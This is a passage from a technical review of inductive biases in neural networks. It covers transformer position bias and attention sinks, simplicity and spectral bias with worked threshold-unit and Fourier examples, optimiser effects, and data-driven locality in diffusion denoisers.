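Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works out the same calculation for any number of tokens and layers. The theory assumes uniform attention and the same mixing weight α in every layer, and it leaves out the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. Each layer then multiplies the sequence by

N = (1 − α)I + αM

where I leaves every position as it is and M replaces each position with the average of itself and everything before it. For a very long prompt and H layers without residual connections, the influence of a token at relative position x (0 for the start, 1 for the end) is

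ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

In an untrained network with one layer, every token in the prompt has the same influence on the output. With two or more layers, influence rises without limit towards the start of the prompt. Residual connections add a spike of size (1 − α)^H at the last token, where H is the number of layers and 1 − α is the weight on the residual connection in each layer.

To test this, Chowdhury gave random weights to Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with 24 layers, and used prompts of 2,048 tokens. An untrained model can't answer questions, so instead of measuring accuracy, Chowdhury calculated how strongly a tiny change to each input token would affect the output at the last position. The ranking of positions predicted by the theory matched the measured ranking almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE, the component that encodes the distance between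 tokens, made almost no difference. Untrained GPT-2 models showed the same U-shape.

The pretrained version of Qwen2-0.5B also had a U-shaped curve. The ratio between its highest and lowest influence was about 1,000, compared with about 100 for the random weights. Chowdhury concludes that ordinary pretraining doesn't overcome the valley that the architecture creates. That is a fair reading, but the ratio also grew tenfold, so the untrained architecture doesn't account for the valley's full depth. In this theory, α depends on the size of the weights, so shuffling the pretrained weights would help show whether their sizes or their arrangement deepened the valley.

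Chowdhury also trained a fresh copy for 100 steps on a pool of 50 documents, and the valley deepened relative to the last token. A run this short is weak evidence of what full pretraining would do.

The two curves also differ at the end of the prompt. In the untrained network, influence keeps falling until the second-to-last token, then jumps at the last one. After pretraining, influence is raised across the final 10–15% of the prompt. A spike on the last token alone doesn't help a passage near the end, so the untrained network explains models' preference for the start of a prompt better than their preference for passages near the end.

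Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) make weaker assumptions in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They let the mixing weight differ between layers, and they allow non-uniform attention as long as later positions attend to later tokens overall than earlier positions do. They prove that, under causal masking, each additional layer either moves influence towards the start or leaves it unchanged. A stronger residual path and any positional encoding that favours nearby tokens both move influence towards the end. These effects often combine into a U-shape, but the theory doesn't require one.

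They tested the theory on ten pretrained models and no untrained ones. They measured the mixing weights in each model, used them to predict each token's influence, and compared the predictions with the measured influence. Their distance score is 0 when the predicted and measured influence are identical and 1 when all the influence is at opposite ends of the prompt. The distance averaged 0.09 over 30 combinations of model and text collection. It rose to 0.62 when they left out the residual path and to 0.60 when they assumed a half-and-half mix in every layer. The half-and-half mix may fail because it puts nearly all the influence on the first token in a deep network, as the third row of the table above shows.

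Herasimchyk and colleagues also strengthened or weakened the attention outputs in six models, and the theory predicted the direction of the resulting shift in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that the balance between attention and the residual path controls influence in trained models, but weaker evidence about where that balance comes from, because training helped set the mixing weights they measured. In the models with RoPE, the attention patterns used in the predictions were also partly learned.

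### Experiments that control the training data

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, reached a different result. They prove that in a network without residual connections, influence converges on the first token as the number of layers grows. They also trained small networks on a retrieval task. Each input contained eight labeled items followed by a query item, and the network had to give the label of the item that matched the query.

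When the match was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favoured early positions, more strongly with more layers, but showed no U-shape. A U-shape appeared in networks with a positional encoding when the match was first half the time and last the other half. It did not appear when the match was always first, always in the middle or always last.

With a causal mask but no positional encoding, a network trained on matches at both ends learned to favour only the first position. The data supported favouring the first and last positions equally, so this preference came from an interaction between data and architecture.

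Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trace the U-shape to what the training task requires a model to retrieve. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model from random weights on lists of 64 nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and the other was to repeat only the last one to seven items. Models trained on the first task had near-perfect recall and usually started from the beginning of the list, while those trained on the second recalled items better the closer they were to the end. When the GPT-2 models were trained on both tasks together, their recall of the whole list became U-shaped. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it now started from either end.

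Architecture also mattered here. A recurrent network, which processes the list in order, also began its recall at the start. T5, whose encoder lets every position use the whole list, was about equally likely to begin anywhere. These results support the idea that processing the list in order produces the preference for the start, although T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways.

Chowdhury found that GPT-2 Small has U-shaped influence across input positions before training. But after Salvatore and colleagues trained it to repeat whole lists, it recalled items from every position almost perfectly. A U-shape before training is therefore not enough to make a trained model fail to recall items in the middle, at least for lists of 64 items.

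Some fully trained chat models don't show the U-shape either. In *Position of Uncertainty*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B in five languages, placing the relevant passage first, in the middle or last. With ordinary prompts in Hindi, Qwen answered 61.9%, 60.9% and 64.3% of questions correctly for the three positions, while Llama answered 72.9%, 67.6% and 64.4%. Llama's accuracy fell steadily from first to last in all five languages. Both models have causal masks and residual connections, so these two features don't determine whether a model favours the start, the end or both.

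More training can also weaken the preference. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), the model Hunyuan-A13B at first assigned much less probability to the right answer when the relevant fact was between 30% and 80% of the way through prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. Further pretraining on long texts substantially reduced this gap.

### What would reconcile these results

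Much of the conflict may arise because the studies measure different things. Chowdhury, like Herasimchyk and colleagues, measures how strongly each token affects the output, while the experiments with controlled data test whether the model retrieves the right item. A token with little influence may still be enough for a correct answer if nothing else in the prompt competes with it. Neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues claim that their theory predicts retrieval accuracy. The architecture may therefore make influence uneven from the start, and the training data may determine how much this harms retrieval.

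The theory of Wu and colleagues leaves out residual connections, which explains another part of the conflict. Their prediction corresponds to the first row of the table, where the end of the prompt has no advantage to begin with.

Researchers could test this explanation by measuring both influence and accuracy in the same networks. They would train copies of one architecture with residual connections, starting from several seeds, on datasets with the answers spread evenly, at both ends, or only in the middle. The prompts would have to be long enough that the networks make mistakes, since accuracy can't show a preference in a network with perfect recall.

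If influence stayed U-shaped in every copy while accuracy followed the position of the answers, both groups of researchers would be right about what they measured. If influence also followed the answers, training could replace the U-shape that the untrained network starts with. If accuracy dipped in the middle even when the answers were evenly spread, the architecture would be contributing directly to the failures users notice.

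### Wrong conclusions from an untrained network

A preference in the untrained network does not necessarily survive training. For example, if one of Francazi and colleagues' classifiers assigns every picture to one class before training, it must lose that preference to become accurate on a balanced set of classes. To claim that an untrained preference explains a trained one, an experimenter has to track the preference through training and show that it persists with different training data.

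A preference that is absent before training may still come from the architecture. In many trained transformers, for example, some attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, even when that token carries little meaning. These attention sinks are absent before training, when attention is close to uniform.

The cause appears to be softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. When there is nothing useful to retrieve, the weight still has to go somewhere, and the first token is a harmless place for it. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, in a task where the network has to respond only at a trigger token, any softmax network that does well must put nearly all its attention on a sink at the other positions. In the paper's experiments, a network retrained with ReLU attention, whose weights can all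 be zero, did the task about as well without a sink.

Larger models behave similarly. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks formed under several variants of softmax, but not under sigmoid attention without normalisation, where the weights don't need to sum to a fixed total. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) gives a different explanation for the link between softmax and sinks, showing that in a simplified model, training itself pushes softmax to concentrate on one token even if the task doesn't require it.

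Sinks also seem to contribute to the preference for the start of a prompt. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers that contained them, recall of whole lists dropped most sharply at the first item, while recall of the last few items hardly changed. Researchers could see the architectural cause only after they changed the attention function and trained the network again. The untrained attention weights are even, so someone who inspected only those might attribute the preference to the training text.

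## Checking whether a preference for simple answers is built in

A common explanation for a default preference is that networks favour simple answers. People use it to explain why image classifiers go by colour, and to predict what goals a trained model will acquire. The usual name for it is simplicity bias, which covers three claims about different sources:

- Most settings of a network's weights make it compute a simple function, even before training. This would put the source in the architecture.
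- Gradient descent, the method of taking small steps that reduce the loss, learns the simple parts of a task first. This would put the source in the optimiser and the length of training.
- The patterns in real data are simple, so any network that learns them well computes a fairly simple function. This would put the source in the data.

Papers define simplicity bias differently. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes it as a tendency that networks have even before training. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the tendency of standard training procedures to find simple models.

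### Three measures of simplicity

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measure the complexity of the function a network computes, trained or untrained. They take a network with two inputs and one output and record its output at 64 × 64 evenly spaced points. The result is like a greyscale picture, and they measure its complexity in three ways.

The first is Fourier frequency. Any such picture is a sum of waves, and a function that changes slowly consists mostly of long waves, which have low frequency. The score is the average frequency, weighted by the size of each wave:

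C = Σ |f(k)| · k / Σ |f(k)|

where k is the frequency and |f(k)| the size of the wave with that frequency. A function made of a wave of size 3 at frequency 1 and a wave of size 1 at frequency 9 scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 9)/4 = 3.

Polynomial order works the same way, but with polynomials in place of waves, so a straight line scores low and a curve with many bends scores high. Compressibility is the size of the dictionary that Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method, builds from the list of outputs. Outputs with repeating patterns need only a small dictionary.

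The three scores rose and fell together across the random networks in the study, but they can differ. For example, a fine, regular checkerboard has a high frequency but compresses very well. Whether a rule counts as simple can therefore depend on the measure, so an experimenter should choose one before looking at the results.

### A single threshold unit

The smallest useful example is a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. There are four possible input pairs, so 2⁴ = 16 functions are possible. The unit can compute 14 of them.

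It can't compute "exactly one of the two", which requires b ≤ 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, which contradicts the fourth. The same argument with the signs reversed rules out the opposite function, "both or neither".

The other 14 functions vary widely in how common they are. If w₁, w₂ and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the geometry of the four conditions determines each function's share.

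| Function | Number of such functions | Share of random settings, each |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0, always 1 | 2 | 27.7% |
| Copy one input, or reverse it | 4 | 4.8% |
| "At least one", or its opposite | 2 | 4.2% |
| "This one but not the other", or its opposite | 4 | 3.5% |
| "Both", or its opposite | 2 | 1.5% |
| "Exactly one", or its opposite | 2 | 0% |

The two constant functions, the simplest, take up 55% of the settings. They would take up 12.5% if all 16 functions were equally common.

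Suppose the training data include (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), all with output 0, but not (1,1). Only "always 0" and "both" fit these data. Among random settings that fit, 27.7/(27.7 + 1.5), or about 95%, output 0 for (1,1). So even without gradient descent, the unit has a strong default preference about a case the data leave open.

Suppose the training data map (0,0) to 0 and both (1,0) and (0,1) to 1. The unit must then output 1 for (1,1), because it can't compute "exactly one", no matter how much data it is trained on. The 95% preference is weaker, since one extra training example can overturn it. A network with a hidden layer can compute "exactly one", but the uneven shares may remain.

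### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the same question in larger networks. The parameter-function map is the rule that assigns to each setting of the weights the function that the network then computes. Many settings give the same function, and P(f) is the chance that random weights give the function f. They apply a bound from information theory:

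P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the highest probability that the function can have.

The bound only sets an upper limit on how common a function of a given complexity can be, so a simple function can still be rare. For example, "both" is about as easy to describe as "at least one", yet it is almost three times rarer in the threshold unit. The bound also doesn't prove that a given map favours some functions over others. It only describes the form a bias would take, so Valle Pérez and colleagues needed an experiment to show that networks have one.

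"Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions" tested a network with seven on/off inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Seven inputs allow 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can compute almost all of them. The paper sampled up to 10 billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The function with rank r had a probability close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), which gives the most common function about 1.1%. All the common functions were highly compressible, and drawing the weights from other distributions made little difference.

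The group estimates that probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, since 10 billion draws can show a range of only about ten orders of magnitude.

Valle Pérez and colleagues generalise from random networks to trained ones by assuming that training is roughly equally likely to reach any weight setting that fits the data. The 95% figure for the threshold unit comes from the same assumption. If it holds, the architecture and the distribution of weights determine what a trained network does wherever the data don't, and the optimiser has little effect.

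### The components that create the bias

*Neural Redshift* shows that a bias towards simple functions is not common to all networks. It depends on particular components:

| Lower complexity | No effect | Higher complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Number of units per layer | Other activation functions, such as tanh and sine |
| Residual connections | Size of the constants added in each unit | More layers |
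| Layer normalisation | | Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does |
| Small weights | | Large weights |

An activation function is the fixed nonlinear function that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Layer normalisation rescales the activity in a layer to a standard average and spread. The effects of depth and weight size depend on the activation function. In networks with tanh or sine, complexity rises steeply as layers are added or weights get larger, while ReLU networks stay simple in both cases.

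Teney and colleagues also built a network whose random weights give every frequency an equal share, so its outputs look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it is practically useless because it has no sensible default for inputs between the training examples.

The network with no preferred frequency also helps to separate the effects of architecture from those of optimisation. Chiang and colleagues had shown that ordinary networks do well on new data even when random search, rather than gradient descent, finds the weights that fit the training set. Teney and colleagues reproduced this with a different loss function but not with the network that has no preferred frequency, so in that experiment the useful bias came from the architecture.

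Researchers also tested whether the initial weights affect this preference. They took an architecture biased towards simplicity and started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex function. The trained network did not end up with a complex solution, so in this case the architecture mattered more than the initial weights.

Transformers with random weights also tend to produce simple outputs. The group gave GPT-2 new random weights 1,000 times, supplied one random token each time, and generated 100 tokens by always taking the most probable one. The sequences were quite compressible. Always taking the most probable token encourages loops, which may partly explain the low complexity. But that procedure was the same for every variant, and complexity still fell when ReLU replaced the default activation function and rose with tanh or sine, so those differences must come from the architecture.

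### Tasks that need a different bias

If the architecture sets a preferred level of complexity, it should help on tasks that match that level and hurt on others. Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) by fitting the activation function to the data. They represented the function as a chain of about 50 short line segments and adjusted the segments until freshly initialised networks did well on held-out examples. Then they fixed the function and trained new networks with it.

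The tuned activation functions barely improved on ReLU for classifying small images. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a smooth version that is already popular. When the same networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing a class, the tuned activation functions clearly helped, and the better networks computed more complex functions.

On 16 tabular datasets, such as electricity records, ordinary networks usually did worse than decision trees, and tuning the networks' activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied by dataset. The largest gains came on 22 algorithmic tasks such as modular addition, where numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. A single activation function tuned on all 22 averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

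This is the best evidence here on the third claim, that real data are simple. Ordinary image classification suits networks that favour simple functions, but some tabular datasets and most of the algorithmic tasks do not. The history of the field may explain the image result. Researchers settled on ReLU by trial and error, largely on image tasks, so their choice may have built some information about images into the architecture. The tuning experiment does this in one step. A finished network's bias can therefore be imposed by its architecture even if someone chose that architecture to suit a particular kind of data.

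In July 2026 the same group asked in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) whether one transformer design can suit all tasks. They replaced the activation function and the softmax in small transformers with tuned curves. The tuned designs learned two to three times faster on addition and nested arithmetic. The gains rarely carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the tuned designs did worse than a standard transformer.

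The gains on language and computer code were small but transferred well. On a collection of children's stories, the best tuned designs changed next-token accuracy by −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points, depending on model size. Standard transformers therefore seem close to a good design for text but far from one for arithmetic. Teney and colleagues did not tune one design on all the algorithmic tasks at once, so a more versatile transformer may exist. Their models were also tiny by current standards, and they accept that the effects may disappear with more data.

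### The order in which networks learn

The second claim concerns what happens during training. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a curve made of ten waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The network learned the low frequencies first, a tendency they call spectral bias. This remained true when the lowest-frequency wave had a tenth of the amplitude of the highest-frequency one, so the network wasn't just learning the largest part of the curve first.

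For networks with one hidden layer, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a learning time proportional to the square of a wave's frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency takes 100 times as long to learn. It also proves that if the units have no added constant, these networks can't learn certain simple, low-frequency functions at all, even though they generally favour low frequencies.

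Spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies before high ones, is related to the first claim. When Rahaman and colleagues added small random changes to a trained network's weights, the high-frequency parts of the function it had learned deteriorated much more than the low-frequency parts. High frequencies need finely adjusted weights, which are rare among random settings and take gradient descent longer to find.

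The data also affect which functions are easy to learn. In another experiment, the group placed the inputs along a closed, flower-shaped curve and trained the network to learn a sum of ten waves along it, with frequencies 20, 40, 60 and so on up to 200. The high frequencies became easier to learn when the curve had more petals. Because the curve winds in and out, a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along the curve, so a target that looks complex along the curve can still be simple for the network. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found spectral bias in image classifiers too, and report that it is sensitive to the low frequencies that are common in natural images.

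Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, describe the order of learning in terms of statistics of the data. The simplest statistics of a class of images are the average value of each pixel and the covariances, which record how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once. If a network uses only simple statistics at some point in training, two things should hold:

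- Giving images of one class the simple statistics of another should make the network assign them to the second class.
- Removing all the higher-order statistics should not reduce its accuracy.

For the first test, the group adjusted the pixel values of each image to match those of another class. A dog adjusted towards the goldfish class still looks like a dog, with slightly redder fur. The networks tended to assign such images to the new class between about 16 and 4,096 training steps, most often at around step 512. For the second test, the group generated images that matched a class only in its averages and covariances. The ones based on photographs look nothing like the class to a person. Networks classified them well early in training and lost this ability later.

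Language models showed a similar pattern on text generated from the frequencies of single tokens or pairs of tokens. Their predictions of such text improved, then got worse, then improved again as the models learned to pick up patterns from the prompt.

A model's preference for simple statistics can appear and disappear during training while the architecture, data and optimiser stay the same. Someone who measures the preference only once may mistake a temporary stage of learning for a permanent bias.

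### When networks ignore a complex feature

The preference for simplicity persisted in experiments by Shah and colleagues. They built datasets in which several features predict the label perfectly but differ in simplicity. They count a feature as simpler if it takes fewer straight pieces to separate the classes using that feature alone. In a linear feature, one class has positive values and the other has negative values. In a five-slab feature, the classes occupy five alternating bands, so separating them takes more pieces.

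One dataset had 50 features, one of them linear and the other 49 five-slab. After training, the group shuffled the values of selected features between examples so that those features no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 others changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for fully connected networks with 249 complex features. When the group removed the linear feature and trained again, the networks learned the five-slab features and reached 100% accuracy, so neither the architecture nor the amount of data had prevented them from learning those features the first time.

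The group repeated this with images that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph in the bottom half. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard convolutional networks relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

The preference also persisted when it reduced accuracy. In another dataset, the linear feature alone allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each seven-slab feature allowed 100%. Fully connected networks still used only the linear feature and scored about 95% on new examples. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this.

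Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on data with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and many useless ones. The weights on the linear feature grow large, while those on the three-slab feature hardly move from their random starting values.

These datasets are artificial, which limits how far the results apply. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, worried about overly broad claims. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier work relied on such data because nobody had a rigorous general definition of a feature.

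### Architecture or optimisation

Shah and colleagues got the same result from very different designs, but this does not rule out the architecture as the source. The designs still had a lot in common, and all of them learned by some form of gradient descent, so the result could come from their shared features or from the training method.

The architecture contributes to the preference, since changing only the activation function can shift it. Teney and colleagues (2025) trained networks on similar pictures that combined digits and photographs, with ten classes. Fully connected ReLU networks relied on the digits, and when only the photograph was informative, they scored no better than the 10% expected from guessing. With the same optimiser, one tuned activation function shifted the networks towards the photographs and another shifted them towards the digits. With enough further training, however,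 the networks came to rely mainly on the digits again, so the outcome also depends on when training stops.

The optimiser also contributes to a preference for simple answers. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser whose updates are equally large in all the directions they affect. In a simple linear network, gradient descent learns the components of a task one at a time, and a component of strength s takes a time proportional to 1/s. A simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed, and each takes a time proportional to √s. With strengths of 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weak component as the strong one, while the simplified Muon learns the weak component in half the time it needs for the strong one.

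They then trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits with either SGD or Muon, adding one bright pixel to each image whose position also indicated the label. On test images where the digit and pixel disagreed, the network trained with SGD ended up following the digit more often, while the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. The architecture and data were identical, so the difference came from the optimiser.

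Another of their experiments challenges the assumption by Valle Pérez and colleagues that training picks evenly among the weights that fit the data. A linear network had to translate from seven input formats to seven output formats, but saw only 14 of the 49 pairings in training. SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly, but SGD found one shared solution that also worked for the other pairings, while the simplified Muon memorised the pairings it had seen. At least one of these optimisers therefore can't have been picking evenly.

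The digit experiment also exposes a weakness in the idea of simplicity. By Shah and colleagues' measure, the pixel is the simpler feature, since a linear rule can extract it perfectly. Yet SGD, which is supposed to have the simplicity bias, relied more on the digit. Dragutinović and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the features. When they made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage over Muon at recognising digits without the pixel. A model can therefore favour a feature for two different reasons, because it is simple to separate or because its signal is large.

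### From simplicity to a particular preference

Suppose a classifier follows colour when colour and shape disagree, and colour is the simpler cue by a measure chosen in advance. All three claims could explain this, so the finding alone does not locate the source. Three experiments would help:

- Train with a different activation function. If the preference changes, the architecture contributes.
- Train with a different optimiser until both networks fit the data equally well, and compare them throughout training. If their preferences differ, optimisation contributes.
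- Change the data so that colour predicts the class only through many alternating bands of hue, while shape follows a simple rule. If the network switches to shape, it was following whichever cue was simpler.

In the last case, the tendency to favour simple rules may be built in, but the preference for colour is not. That preference depends on colour being the simpler cue in that dataset, so it results from an interaction between the data and the learner.

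A simplicity bias also can't explain a preference between equally simple rules. In the threshold unit, 4.8% of random settings produce "copy x₁" and another 4.8% produce "copy x₂". If trained units consistently copied x₁, there would have to be another cause, which could be as minor as the scale used to measure x₁. If x₁ takes the values 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, "copy x₁" rises to 16.6% of random settings and "copy x₂" falls to 0.6%, even though neither rule has become simpler to describe and x₁ carries no more information about the label than before.

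## Computing what the data alone would teach

An untrained control shows what a network does before the data have had any effect. It is also possible to leave the network out and calculate what the data would teach a learner that lacks the suspected architectural feature. This takes three steps:

- Measure the regularity in the training data that might produce the preference.
- Work out what a learner without the suspected feature would do with that regularity.
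- Compare the result with the trained network.

Researchers have carried out all three steps for diffusion models, which generate images. These models often estimate a pixel's colour mostly from nearby pixels. This preference, called locality, could come from the convolutional design many of them use or from the photographs they are trained on.

### Why a perfect denoiser would only copy

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Leaving out a rescaling that many models apply, the network receives

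y = x + σn

where x is a training image, n contains a random number for every pixel, and σ sets the amount of noise. The network outputs an estimate of x, and the loss is the squared difference between the two. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps.

Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the best estimate is a weighted average of the candidates. If the candidates are the training images x₁, x₂ and so on, the exact optimum is

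f(y) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²)

where ‖y − xᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all pixels. Training images that are closer to the noisy input get more weight.

Suppose each image has only one pixel, and the two training images have brightness 0 and 1. The noisy input is 0.6. If σ is 1, the weights are 0.475 and 0.525, and the estimate is 0.525. If σ is 0.1, the second image gets 99.995% of the weight, and the estimate is almost exactly 1. As the noise falls, the optimal estimate approaches a single training image, so a model that reached this optimum could only reproduce its training images. Real diffusion models often produce new images, so something must keep them from reaching it.

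### An explanation based on convolution

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute this to two features of convolutional networks. One is locality, meaning here that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. The other is shift symmetry, meaning that moving the input moves the output by the same amount, because the same filters process every position.

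They worked out the best possible denoiser under each constraint:

- With shift symmetry alone, the model can generate only shifted copies of the training images.
- With locality alone, each pixel compares its patch with patches at the same place in the training images. Distant parts of a picture can then follow different training images.
- With both constraints, each pixel can follow a patch from anywhere in any training image, so the result is a mosaic of patches.

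Suppose the training set consists of one black image and one white image, and the patches are 3×3 pixels. The constrained denoiser can generate a huge number of black-and-white patterns in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch.

The theory predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave it the same starting noise as a trained network and compared the two outputs using r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and can be negative for a very bad one. On each of four standard datasets, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the network that the theory predicted best. The theory even reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of the picture are then drawn independently, and the number of legs can come out wrong.

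For a network that also had attention, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact optimum. Locality therefore predicts much of what these networks generate, but that doesn't show why they are local.

The theory doesn't derive the size of the patches either. Kamb and Ganguli measured it in trained networks, where it shrank as the noise fell, and used the measurements in their calculation. One of their architectures, a small ResNet, could use at most a 17×17 area of a 32×32 image at each step. But their U-Net, which shrinks the image and then enlarges it again, could use the whole image, so its design didn't force it to use small patches.

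### The correlation of nearby pixels

Natural scene statistics are measured regularities of photographs, such as how often edges occur at each orientation. The important one for denoising is the correlation between pixel values. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface under the same light, so they tend to be similar, and the similarity weakens with distance.

The same regularity appears when a photograph is broken down into waves. The power of the waves at frequency k falls roughly as 1/k^(2+ε), where ε is often between 0.1 and 0.3 (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026, *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*). Broad areas of light and dark therefore account for much more of the variation than fine detail does.

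This makes neighbours useful for denoising. If two pixels usually have almost the same brightness, the noisy value of one is also evidence about the other.

A linear denoiser is a simple learner that can use this evidence. It estimates each clean pixel as a weighted sum of all the noisy pixels, so the estimate is Wy, where y is the noisy image and W is a table of weights. It has no convolution and no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours.

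To find the best weights, subtract the average image, so that every pixel has mean zero. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the clean images, which records how each pair of pixels varies together. The noise has variance σ² in every pixel and is independent of the image. The weights are best when the remaining error is uncorrelated with every noisy pixel, since otherwise a change in the weights would reduce the error further. In symbols,

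E[(Wy − x)yᵀ] = 0

where E is the average over images and noise. The average of xyᵀ is Σ, because the noise is unrelated to the image, and the average of yyᵀ is Σ + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. So W(Σ + σ²I) = Σ, which gives

W = Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹

Engineers call this the Wiener filter. The only quantities in the formula are the covariance of the data and the amount of noise.

Take two pixels with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and noise with variance 1. Then Σ has 1s on the diagonal and ρ elsewhere, and multiplying out the formula gives

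weight on the pixel itself = (2 − ρ²)/(4 − ρ²)

weight on the other pixel = ρ/(4 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.9, the other pixel's weight is 0.9/3.19 = 0.28. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 0.1/3.99 = 0.025. The learner is the same in both cases, so the difference in weight comes from the data. In a full image, the weights also depend on all the other correlations, but if nearby pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones are not, the linear denoiser will still rely mostly on nearby pixels.

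The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of noise.

| Noise variance | Correlation 0.9: pixel itself | Correlation 0.9: other pixel | Correlation 0.1: pixel itself | Correlation 0.1: other pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.091 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.001 |

When the noise is strong, a highly correlated neighbour is almost as useful as the pixel itself. As the noise falls, the pixel's own value becomes nearly enough, so the area that matters shrinks. Kamb and Ganguli had to measure this pattern in trained networks.

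### Comparing the calculation with trained networks

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues made this comparison in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (NeurIPS 2025). For each network, they measured how much a small change to each input pixel changes one output pixel. They call the resulting map the sensitivity field, which for a linear denoiser is one row of W.

The measured sensitivity field depends on which output the experimenter uses. A diffusion model can estimate either the clean image or the noise, and either estimate can be converted into the other. At high noise levels, the clean estimate is close to the average image, so the estimated noise in a pixel is roughly the pixel's value minus the average image's value there. The sensitivity field of the noise estimate then looks very local, even if the same network uses a wide area to estimate the image. Lukoianov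 and colleagues therefore used the image estimate.

A U-Net and a diffusion transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small, varied photographs, had sensitivity fields similar to each other's and to those of the linear denoiser. In all three models, the fields shrank as the noise fell. The transformer showed this kind of locality even though attention lets every part of its input affect every other part, so convolution is not necessary for it.

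On varied photographs, however, both explanations predict roughly the same round patch. Their predictions differ more on CelebA-HQ, a dataset of centred faces, where the eyes are always in about the same places and distant pixels can be strongly correlated. A U-Net trained on these faces had sensitivity fields that followed facial structure and varied with the position of the output pixel, whereas shift symmetry would make them the same everywhere. Kamb and Ganguli had also found that a U-Net trained on faces matched their theory better when the theory didn't assume shift symmetry.

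Lukoianov and colleagues then changed the correlations directly. They added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour, and trained new U-Nets from scratch. Because the colours averaged out to zero, the average image stayed the same. The formula for the linear denoiser predicts that the share of this pattern that survives denoising is

γ²m/(γ²m + 3σ²)

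where γ is the strength of the letter and m is the number of pixels in it. If γ is 0.1 and the letter covers 100 pixels, the share is 25% at a noise variance of 1 and 97% at 0.01. Each pixel changes very little, but all the changes within the letter go together, so they can stand out from the noise.

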